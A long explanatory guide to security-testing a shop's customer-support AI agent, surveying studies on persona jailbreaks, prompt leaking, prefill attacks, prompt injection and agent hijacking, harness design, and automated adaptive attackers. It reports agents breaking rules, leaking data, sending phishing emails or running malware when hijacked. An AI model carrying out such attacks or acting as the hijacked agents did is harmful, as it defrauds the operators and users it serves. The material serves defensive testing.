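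The shop can also compare each answer with the text of the prompt. Gakh and Bahsi point out that this works even when the canary is missing, though it takes more computing. But no text search will detect a prompt that the model has scrambled in a way the shop did not foresee.

### Controlled tests of persona override

A model that answers a harmful request in character might have answered it anyway, so a persona test needs a comparison. *Objective Matters* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, rewrites each test request with five templates. One introduces a character that claims to have no restrictions, and another proposes an alternative role. The study uses the same templates for every model, fine-tuning objective and amount of training, so a difference between two results cannot come from a better-written attack. If the shop fine-tunes its model on old customer chats, it can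 use the same design to compare the model before and after.

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports the percentage of requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and TrustLLM, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini refused. It compares refusals with and without a persona prompt, then adds three defences in turn.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
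|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 98.7 | 84.8 | 99.2 | 90.9 |
| With persona | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Persona, with a warning in the system prompt | 5.0 | 6.9 | 48.5 | 18.8 |
| Persona, after GPT-4o has reworded it | 30.2 | 22.4 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| Persona, with a prompt that puts safety first | 18.5 | 26.6 | 16.2 | 11.2 |

The warning in the third row, which is like one the shop might write itself, tells the model that it knows right from wrong and will not easily adopt a bad persona. On GPT-4o it restored about half of the refusals in one test set and a fifth in the other, but on GPT-4o-mini it had almost no effect. A developer who tests such a warning on a large model and then releases the product on a cheap one could easily overestimate how much the warning helps.

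These figures count refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal can still be vague or useless, so they probably overstate the harm. Both models are also old. The bigger problem for the shop is again that the requests were for harmful content. A $5,000 refund is forbidden only by the shop's own rules, so the shop has to measure how a persona affects the model's compliance with them.

### Whether a leak predicts an obeyed persona

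There is some reason to expect the two weaknesses to occur together, because in both the model lets a user's message override the developer's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had both weaknesses, as they also leaked their codes in the audit by Serpa and colleagues.

But leaking is so common that a leak is weak evidence of any other weakness. Suppose that half of all models obey personas, that all of those also leak, and that 86% of all models leak. Even with this strongest possible link, learning that a model leaks would raise the estimated chance that it obeys personas only from 50% to 58% (0.5 / 0.86). If the link were that strong, learning that a model does not leak would be more informative, because it would mean the model does not obey personas.

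Results for individual models suggest that keeping a canary code secret is not a reliable sign of resistance to jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken. In the canary audit, Grok 4.5 revealed the code, but the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro kept it secret, as did Fable 5 and Sol.

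Claude Opus 4.8 shows the opposite mismatch. It revealed its code, yet scored 100 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks in a comparison published by the cloud company Ubicloud. It scored 80.5 for data protection, which combines a password-guarding game with 25 probes for personal data. The two scores are related, since DeepSeek V4 Pro came last of Ubicloud's four models on both. But DeepSeek's gap was even wider, with 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks and 62.2 for data protection.

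The results from these five models are enough to show that one test can't replace the other. They are too few to establish a correlation, since the test conditions differed and most of the jailbreak tests did not measure persona attacks separately. OpenAI also reported instruction hierarchy and jailbreaking separately when it published its tests of Anthropic's models in August 2025.

The shop can run a small test to find out whether personas cause its own model's failures. It writes, say, 20 requests that break its rules, half for protected information and half for improper refunds. It sends each request plainly and then within each of the same few personas, repeating each version the same number of times, and scores the tool calls as well as the answers. If the model pays improper refunds only when given a persona, the persona is the cause. If it also pays them on plain requests, the problem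 is simpler, because the model breaks the rule without a persona.

### Official tests of DeepSeek and its successors

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

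The hijacking result is closer to the shop's situation because the shop's agent reads email from strangers. But the twelvefold ratio is hard to use without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The evaluation also served a political purpose. NIST carried it out under a presidential plan for American AI, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The canary audit partly supports NIST's findings. All three DeepSeek models revealed the code and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did not, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, another of the American models in NIST's evaluation, also revealed it.

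Official testers at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have since examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST reports that they found it well behind the latest frontier models at cyberattacks, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping an agent develop exploits. That finding matters much more to a company building a coding agent than to a shop whose agent cannot run code.

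Independent tests show that models still differ widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often such instructions compromised a model within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, 94.3% within 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% per attack. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro notes that a developer also cannot patch copies already in use, so a jailbreak that works on them keeps working. One advantage for a team running such a copy is that the model will not change without notice.

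A bare model's settings can matter as much as which model it is. A LessWrong post, *from safety research prompt to cross model universal*, reports that one jailbreak, tested on 179 harmful requests, succeeded against Kimi K2.5 99.4% of the time with reasoning switched off and 23.5% with reasoning set high. Those figures come from a single run, and reasoning did not help some earlier Gemini and Grok models. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares the same model on Moonshot's service, with reasoning and a provider's filter on, and on an outside host with neither. A published rate applies to the shop only if the shop runs the model in a similar way, so switching off reasoning to save money would call for a retest.

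### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the opening of the answer

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Moonshot's newest model for FAR.AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests. This is the largest gap in any of these tests, and it comes from an input that most customers never use.

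Normally the harness ends its input with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model writes everything after it. In prefilling, someone else writes the first words after the marker. If those words begin to help with the request, the model is unlikely to go on to refuse it.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its whole input and can prefill its responses at will. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that such models must rely mainly on internal safeguards, whereas closed models typically also have external defences. The 99.4% figure is relevant to someone worried about terrorists downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it matters to a shop that builds its support agent on the same model only if the harness lets a stranger write in the model's turn.

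A well-built harness puts a customer's words in a user message and starts the model's turn itself. But some convenient features can let customers write part of the agent's side of the conversation. A chat page may keep the conversation in the customer's browser and send all of it back with each new message, which lets the customer change what the agent supposedly said. A button that continues an unfinished reply can have the same effect if the customer can edit the reply first. The shop can prevent both with a deterministic check, by storing the conversation on its own server and rejecting any message from a browser that is labeled as the agent's. A tester can confirm that the check works by sending such a message.

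Any customer can still try a weaker form of the attack by asking the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. Gakh and Bahsi included such requests in the 11,000 messages they sent to GPT-4o. Only about 2% of the messages extracted the instructions, but requests of this type succeeded most often. The shop therefore keeps them on its list, along with personas and requests for the prompt. The harness cannot stop customers from typing any of these into the chat window unless it closes the chat.

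Developers should be careful about dismissing a weakness just because the design seems to keep attackers away from it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the product's security measures made the flaws impossible to exploit, but it then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and got past the protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. Before the shop drops prefilling from its list, a tester should try to reach the model's turn through the running product, including through email and web pages.

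## Experiments that swap the model or the harness and hold the other fixed

To measure how many of a model's failures a harness stops, researchers run the same attacks on one model inside several harnesses, or on several models inside one harness. An audit of the bare model can't measure this. The results matter to the shop because it has settled on its cheap model but can still change everything around it. Two recent studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the model or the harness matters more.

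### Harmless tasks that separate defence from incompetence

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested web agents, which operate a browser for a user. They paired each of six open-source harnesses with each of seven models and gave every pair 505 attack tasks on web pages, adapted from earlier security datasets. In 160 tasks the user asked for something harmful. Another 158 tested prompt injection through the page, and 187 used deceptive designs such as fake pop-ups. Scripts in the pages recorded what the agent clicked, typed or downloaded, so scoring the page-based attacks did not depend on the agent's own account or the harness's logs.

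An agent that does not enter a credit-card number in a fraudulent form may have recognised the trick, or it may have failed to operate the form. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each attack with a harmless task that needs the same steps. If the attack tries to cause an unsafe download, for example, the harmless version removes the trick and simply asks for a download. An attack that fails counts as a defence only if the agent completes the harmless version. If the agent fails at both, the result is a capability failure, which they leave out of the attack success rate:

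attack success rate = attack successes / (attack successes + defences)

By this measure, 32.55% of attacks succeeded across the open-source harnesses. The defence rate is the remaining share.

Excluding capability failures changes the results noticeably. Agent-E had the highest defence rate of the six harnesses, but 39% of its results were capability failures, compared with 15% for Skyvern 2.0. Attacks on Agent-E succeeded in only about 12.4% of all tasks, but in 20.2% once capability failures were excluded. A tester who counted every failed attack as a defence would have overrated it. The correction is imperfect, because an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. When Wu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times with two of the models, the results had an average standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

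The shop can pair its own attacks with harmless tasks in the same way. It could match an attempt to obtain a $5,000 refund with a legitimate $40 refund that uses the same order lookup and refund tool. If the agent cannot issue the $40 refund, its failure to issue the larger one is weak evidence that its defences work. An agent that completes the harmless tasks may still be unsafe. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 such pairs for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless tasks but still caused verified harm in 20.9% of the risky ones.

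Some of the web tasks contained no attack text. In one, a form for choosing a course included a field for a credit-card number. With the SeeAct harness, the agent acted unsafely in 50.0% of the injection tasks without attack text and 49.4% of those with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack wording sometimes triggers a model's safety training, while an ordinary-looking field does not. The shop should therefore include some pages and emails that only ask for more than the task requires, such as a courier's form with a field for the customer's date of birth.

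### Why one harness can help one model and not another

With GPT-4o as the model, the defence rate was 83.8% in Agent-E and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0, a 41-point gap that cannot be due to the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, Skyvern 2.0 had the higher rate, so the GPT-4o result does not show that Agent-E is safer with every model.

| Model | Defence rate in Agent-E | Defence rate in Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
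| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.2% | 77.6% |

To test whether such reversals were more than chance, Wu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. If p is the probability of a defence, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the regression describes their logarithm as a sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = harness + model + (harness × model) + attack category + task

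The task term accounts for every pair facing the same tasks, some of which are harder than others. The term in brackets is the interaction. Without it, switching from Skyvern 2.0 to Agent-E would multiply the odds of a defence by the same factor for every model.

The rates in the table show that this assumption can fail badly. GPT-4o's odds of defence are about 0.75 in Skyvern 2.0 and 5.2 in Agent-E, an increase by a factor of 6.9. Applying the same factor to Opus 4.5's odds in Skyvern 2.0 gives a predicted defence rate of 96% in Agent-E, but the measured rate was 75%.

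The harness, the model and the interaction between them all had significant effects, each with a p-value below 10^−45. The p-values are that small partly because the analysis included thousands of results, and they don't measure the size of the effects. The effects remained significant when Wu and colleagues relabelled the capability failures in the most extreme ways. The interaction matters most for the shop, because a model and a harness that each score well can still score badly together, so the shop has to test the pair it will release.

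Wu and colleagues then kept GPT-4o and changed one component of a harness at a time, using 100 sampled tasks for each type of attack. When they removed the instruction to keep to the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0's planning prompt, the share of remaining web-page attacks that the planning stage stopped fell from 71% to 54%. In Agent-E, the component that plans the next step received only another component's summary of the task. Giving it the user's original request as well raised the share from 19% to 44%.

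Both changes altered only what the model read. Swapping whole harnesses changes both that text and the rest of the software, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered comparison of harness designs, acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of a design's structure from that of its prompts. The shop can borrow a good instruction without adopting a new harness, but editing a few sentences of the system prompt could also invalidate a good test result.

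An agent can also stop following its instructions partway through a task. In one run, Skyvern 1.0 had a written rule against giving out sensitive information and at first left a credit-card field empty. It then failed to notice that the form had been submitted successfully, tried again several times, and eventually entered the number. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed this.

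### The argument that the model dominates

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojan Horse*, a study led by the Chinese company Baidu, that the model matters more than the harness. They studied coding agents, which read, change and run software. Their automated attacker hid harmful code in a software project so that an agent would trigger it during ordinary work. It tested each version on a particular agent and revised the attack until it worked or the budget ran out. The researchers made the 384 successful projects into a benchmark and replayed them on other combinations of four harnesses and 12 models. Ordinary code checked whether the harm had occurred.

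When Yang and colleagues changed the model and kept the harness, the average attack success rate moved by 22 to 31 points. When they changed the harness and kept the model, it moved by at most 9.1 points for DeepSeek V4-Flash, 7.7 for GPT-5.6-Luna, and less than 3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in every harness, between 27.6% and 29.4%. The researchers conclude that the model mainly determines an agent's security and the harness only adjusts it. They advise developers to choose a model for its safety first and an agent for its tools second.

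*ActBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office and computer work, supports the same conclusion. Changing only the model changed attack success by 84.3%, while changing the harness had a smaller effect. With DeepSeek V4-Pro as the model, attacks succeeded in at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every harness tested. If this result applies to all harnesses, it is discouraging for a team with a vulnerable model.

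### The same model with opposite results

Which harness is safer seems to depend on the model and the attack. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), Bagmar and Saraf edited a project's documentation so that an agent following it would install software from an untrusted source. They ran the same model on identical copies of the project in two coding harnesses, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Opus 4.8 caught one attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. On a variant that used an outside web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot CLI. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.0001 and 0.00001).

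Neither harness was safer against every attack, and Bagmar and Saraf attribute the reversal to the different protections in the two harnesses. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act if it has flagged something suspicious. Copilot CLI's system prompt includes more about security, and it led the models to treat the outside address as suspicious but not a source on the user's own computer.

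*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which an attacker's text enters the agent's memory, a reusable skill, a tool description or a shared file, and takes effect later, during a harmless request. It scored each of 328 cases on a scale from 100, if the agent never touched the poisoned content, down to 0, if the whole attack ran to completion. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code, where 16.9% of attacks succeeded, and 62.3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where 4.0% did. Each case was run only once, but a fourfold difference over about 300 cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

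Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect of this kind in *HarnessRisk*, where they hid instructions in settings, extensions, messages and other material that an agent handles. With GLM-5.2 as the model, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time in the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Of the four models they tested in all three harnesses, MiniMax M3 was safest in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was safest in Nanobot.

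*SkillHarm* (2026) found that both the model and the harness affected how vulnerable coding agents were to attacks through reusable skills. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable in a harness called OpenCode than in Codex. In one of two settings, Claude Opus 4.7 was much more vulnerable in OpenCode than in Claude Code, but Opus 4.7 was still less vulnerable than GPT-5.4 when both ran in OpenCode.

### Testing explanations for the clash

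To make the studies easier to compare, the table gives each result as the difference in attack success rate between the best and worst options when only the model or only the harness changes.

| Study | Options compared | Spread between models in one harness | Spread between harnesses with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 7 models, 6 harnesses | 9 to 35 points | 17 to 41 points |
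| Yang and colleagues | 4 models, 4 harnesses | 22 to 31 points | under 3 to 9 points |
| Bai and colleagues | 4 models, 3 harnesses | 43 to 51 points | 16 to 42 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 models, 2 harnesses | 53 points | 13 points |

All four experiments found that the model matters. The harness also mattered in all but Yang and colleagues' experiment, where it made little difference. The spread in results tends to grow with the number of options, so comparing six models with only two harnesses, as in the last row, makes the model's effect look larger relative to the harness's.

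One possible explanation is that the web harnesses differed more from each other. Some read a page as text and others as a screenshot, and some have a separate component that interprets the user's request. Coding harnesses may differ less in the features that affect an attack. Bagmar and Saraf examined four, including two that Yang and colleagues used, and found that none automatically checked the name, source or version of software before installing it. All four left that decision to the model or a person. Replacing one harness with another can't help much if none of them checks what the attack targets.

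This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same harnesses produced large differences in other studies. Zhang and colleagues measured a 13-point difference between Claude Code and Codex CLI, with Codex CLI safer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6-Luna and V4-Flash were somewhat safer in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 varied by less than 3 points between harnesses in that experiment but by 42 points in Bai and colleagues' study, although both included OpenClaw.

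The route of the attack seems to explain these results better. Bai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues attacked through settings, extensions and memory, which the harness itself loads and stores. The hidden code in *Trojan Horse* ran as part of work the user had requested, which a coding harness has to allow. These results suggest that a harness can make a large difference where it controls the step an attack depends on, and very little where the only obstacle is whether the model notices something odd. However, none of these studies ran both kinds of attack on the same pairs. They also scored attacks differently, as Bai and colleagues relied on a judge model, which can make errors, while Yang and colleagues used fixed checks.

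Averages can also hide the effect of a harness. Sonnet 4.6 caught the outside web address 10 out of 10 times in Copilot CLI and 0 out of 10 in Claude Code, and the results were reversed for a poisoned configuration file. Its average over the two attacks was 50% in both harnesses, which makes it look as if the harness made no difference. Yang and colleagues' figures average over four kinds of harm and attacks made for three different agents, so they could hide some differences in the same way.

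Replaying old attacks does not explain why the harness mattered so little in *Trojan Horse*, because the other three studies in the table also used fixed attacks and found larger effects. But it may exaggerate a strong model's advantage. Replayed attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 less than 30% of the time. When the automated attacker worked directly on Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, it succeeded on 64.7% of projects, compared with 73% to 75% for the other three agents in their usual configurations. The safest pair's lead shrank to about 10 points. The replayed and direct success rates are not strictly comparable, because the direct attacker had several attempts at each project and a replayed attack had one, but a determined attacker of the shop would also have several.

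The result of a comparison can also depend on which outcome is measured. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex CLI had a better overall score than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code (62.3 against 58.7) because attacks on it tended to stop earlier, yet those attacks succeeded three times as often (4.0% against 1.3%). Bagmar and Saraf tested Opus 4.8 on a project that called for software with a publicly known vulnerability. The model installed the software in all 30 runs in each harness, then warned the user in 28 runs in Claude Code and 15 in Copilot CLI. The shop loses money when a refund goes out, so it should compare versions by completed refunds and use the earlier stages of the attacks to decide where to add a new check.

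The claim that the model matters more than the harness therefore holds for the average result of replayed attacks that the harnesses had no specific check to stop. We can infer little from it about a harness that has such a check. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one, about 400 lines of code that examines software before Claude Code installs it. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they designed it for, including software with known vulnerabilities that every model had installed. It missed an attack that arrived in an error message, though every model had caught that attack. They did not test the check against an attacker who knew how it worked.

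### What model updates changed

A team that cannot choose another model may still receive a new version of the one it has, which can make attacks much less likely to succeed. When Yang and colleagues replayed attacks in the OpenClaw harness, the attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against GLM-5.2, 41.9% against GLM-5.3-Flash and 28.4% against GLM-5.3, so the full update roughly halved the rate. But a more powerful variant of a model is not necessarily safer. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 61.4%, did no better than the lighter V4-Flash, at 53.6%.

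Model updates can also increase misconduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, by 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. The agents broke rules while pursuing a goal, with no attacker involved, so the figures do not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

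*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks with an automated attacker. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of the gain was lost in the small update to Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical and operational requests, Fable 5 on requests for information, and Fable 5.1 on requests involving persuasion. A team that retested only the attacks that had worked on the previous version could therefore easily miss the new weakness.

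If old attacks stop working on a new model version, the developer may have made the model more robust in general or may have fixed only those attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) addresses this by developing new attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and replaying each set on the other generations. When a new model version triggers a retest, the shop can do the same on a small scale by replaying its old attacks to check for regressions and giving testers some time to find new ones.

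### Working with a model that cannot change

The shop's remaining option is to improve the harness, but adding safety features does not always make a product safer. In *Enmo Safety*, a small study by Intel researchers, Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a harness for teams in this position. It checks each request for suspicious wording, adds matching safety guidance to the prompt, marks outside documents as untrusted data and filters the output. An automated process then revised the harness's rules and prompts. They compared the model in the revised harness with the bare model on 150 test items.

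| | Claude Haiku 4.5, bare | Haiku 4.5 with harness | GPT-5.3-Codex, bare | GPT-5.3-Codex with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 8.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 10.7% |

The harness reduced successful injections but increased harmful answers. Haiku refused every harmful request without the harness, but with it wrote some political misinformation and gave some professional advice framed as fiction. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a line in the harness's prompt that was meant to reduce needless refusals. It told the model not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms.

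None of these differences was statistically significant. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the harness corrected 4 items and spoiled 10. If the harness had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The fall in obeyed injections on that model is also doubtful because the judge had counted a summary that mentioned an injected instruction as obeying it. After Khan and colleagues corrected this and tested new items, GPT-5.3-Codex obeyed no injections with or without the harness.

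A later round with six models was more encouraging for weak ones. The harness lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B, the two models that had done worst on their own. The other four showed no significant change. These two reductions have p-values of about 0.035, but they come from 18 tests. If the harness did nothing and the tests were independent, at least two would fall below 0.05 up to 23% of the time. Marking outside text as untrusted data was enough to stop every injection on all six models, so the shop should do that with its email and web pages.

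The same round exposed another harmful instruction. When the keyword check found nothing suspicious, the harness told the model so and encouraged it to complete the task. A harmful request worded to get past the check therefore also triggered this encouragement. On one model, the harness raised the share of disguised harmful tasks that the agent completed from 12% to 28% (from 3 to 7 of 25). Rewording the instruction lowered the share to 8%, but the agent then refused more harmless tasks. The shop should check its own prompt for similar reassurance, such as a line telling the agent that a customer has passed a security check.

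Studies differ on whether weak or strong models benefit more from a change of harness. *Enmo Safety* found the clearest gains on weak models. *V3AST-Bench* found that the choice of harness mattered more for strong models, and that weak ones remained vulnerable in all five harnesses tested. Both results could hold if existing harnesses rely heavily on the model's judgement, which a weak model lacks, and a harness built for safety can make up for some of that lack.

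*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested that second possibility by building a separate harness for each of 15 combinations of model and field of work, without changing the model. On average, the success rate fell from 50.9% to 12.6% for attacks by the user and from 40.4% to 7.4% for attacks hidden in outside content. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 3.3 percentage points. In one field, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a short policy and two checks that judged the meaning of an action, while the less safe GLM-5 needed more fixed rules in code and a record of where information came from. On another benchmark, an adaptive attacker with 16 attempts at each task succeeded on fewer than 18% of tasks.

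General-purpose defences did less well. Two that Li and colleagues used for comparison gave no protection in telecom customer service, where the harmful actions used the same tools as ordinary work. The shop has this problem too, since fraudulent and proper refunds go through the same function. A rule that compares the refund with the order, the delivery date and the $100 limit will distinguish them, which a filter that looks for dangerous tools will not. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also puts controls on tool use inside the harness, along with input filters, checks on each action and a way to undo damage. Together these reduced attack success by about 42% on average across three harnesses.

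The shop can measure what its defences contribute by running the same attacks, with their harmless partners, on several copies of the agent connected to simulated payments and mail. One copy has only the model, the basic instructions and the tools. Another has the full harness, and each of the rest has the harness with one defence removed. If removing a defence changes nothing over repeated runs, the shop should not count on it. If removing one lowers the attack success rate, that defence is probably doing harm, as the permissive lines did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The harmless partners show whether attacks succeeded less often because the agent had stopped doing its job.

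These comparisons will probably show that the cheap model matters much more for some harms than for others. Code can block an excessive refund whatever the model decides, and a test with a worst-case model can check that block directly. An unauthorised promise is harder to block because the harm is in the wording of an answer that goes straight to the customer. The shop still depends on the model to avoid such promises, unless staff must approve any message that offers a discount, or the agent is limited to prepared wording on prices and refunds.

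## Attack campaigns: fixed test lists, automated attackers and human contests

Running the same attacks on several copies of the agent shows what each defence contributes, but only against those attacks. The shop can take attacks from a published list, have a program generate and revise them, or ask people to find them. A list costs little to run and finds weaknesses already described by others. Programs and people cost more but can find new weaknesses, though both tend to reuse whatever worked last time.

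### How scanners combine their parts

A scanner sends stored attacks to a model or product and scores the answers. It usually has probes, transformations and scorers. A probe supplies a request that the product should refuse. A transformation rewrites the request, for example by translating it or wrapping it in role-play. A scorer decides whether the answer counts as a failure. Most probes work with most transformations, so even a short list of probes can produce many attempts. For example, 30 probes in five versions, each sent ten times, make 1,500 attempts.

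*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes three widely used tools. NVIDIA's garak has dozens of categories of probe, including prompt injection, and detectors that examine the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a toolkit. A programmer chains together its converters, which can also turn text into images or sound, and chooses a scorer, such as a true/false rule or a second model. With Promptfoo, a developer describes the tests in a configuration file, and plugins generate attacks and grade the results.

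These tools suit regression testing, which runs the same attacks before and after a change to check whether it made the product worse. If the shop rewrites its system prompt and the same 1,500 attempts produce 40 improper refunds instead of 4, the new prompt almost certainly caused the increase. The shop should run the scanner against the finished agent and write its own scorer, which PyRIT allows, to read the payment records.

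A good score on a test list is much less informative than a bad one, partly because many lists contain only single messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 bare models with both single messages and conversations. GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the single-message attacks and 24.7% of the conversations. A conversation gives the attacker several chances, which probably explains part of the rise, but the failure rate of Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. The models' ranking on single messages did not predict their ranking in conversation. PyRIT can run conversational attacks too, so a team with such a tool need not limit itself to single messages.

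### What happens when the attacker adapts

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows that a fixed list of attacks can be badly misleading. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test bed in which an agent does routine work with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools while exposed to hidden text meant to give it a different task. Their agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo hijacked the agent 11% of the time.

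Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some tasks in one of AgentDojo's four environments and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the shop's agent to hijack it.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A single average doesn't show that some tasks were much harder than others, or that some mattered more. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, but large thefts of files rarely succeeded.

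*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In one automated method, a language model writes a batch of injections, a program tries them on the defended agent, and another model scores each from 1 to 10 by how close it came to the goal. The first model then receives a selection of past attempts with their scores and writes new versions, with up to 800 queries per task.

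The table gives the share of 80 AgentDojo tasks on which an attack succeeded, using either one stock attack or the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters around outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
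| PIGuard (filter for injections) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A tester who used only the stock attack would have called GPT-5 Mini safe even without a defence. The comparison favours the search, which had hundreds of tries at each task but rarely needed them all. Across the models and defences tested, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, few enough for a patient customer to type in an afternoon.

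These results also qualify Khan and colleagues' finding that marking outside text as untrusted stopped every injection on six models. Spotlighting relies on a similar idea, and the search defeated it on nearly every task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did help GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would close that gap. The shop should keep its markings, since they add little overhead and stop simple attacks, but it shouldn't rely on them to protect the refund tool. PIGuard looks better in the table, but with the filter in place, the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%.

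The search left out agents that fix their plan before they read any outside text. In most of the chosen tasks, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These agents can do fewer jobs, because many jobs depend on the contents of an email or web page. But better wording does not help an attacker change a decision when the design keeps untrusted text away from it, or exceed a refund limit set in code.

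### Automated campaigns and what they count

An automated campaign can now be quick and easy to start. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode describe the company's product, an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from a request in ordinary language. They used it to attack Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, with 68 harmful goals. In about three hours, and without anyone writing code, the agent ran 674 attacks consisting of 7,727 trials. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

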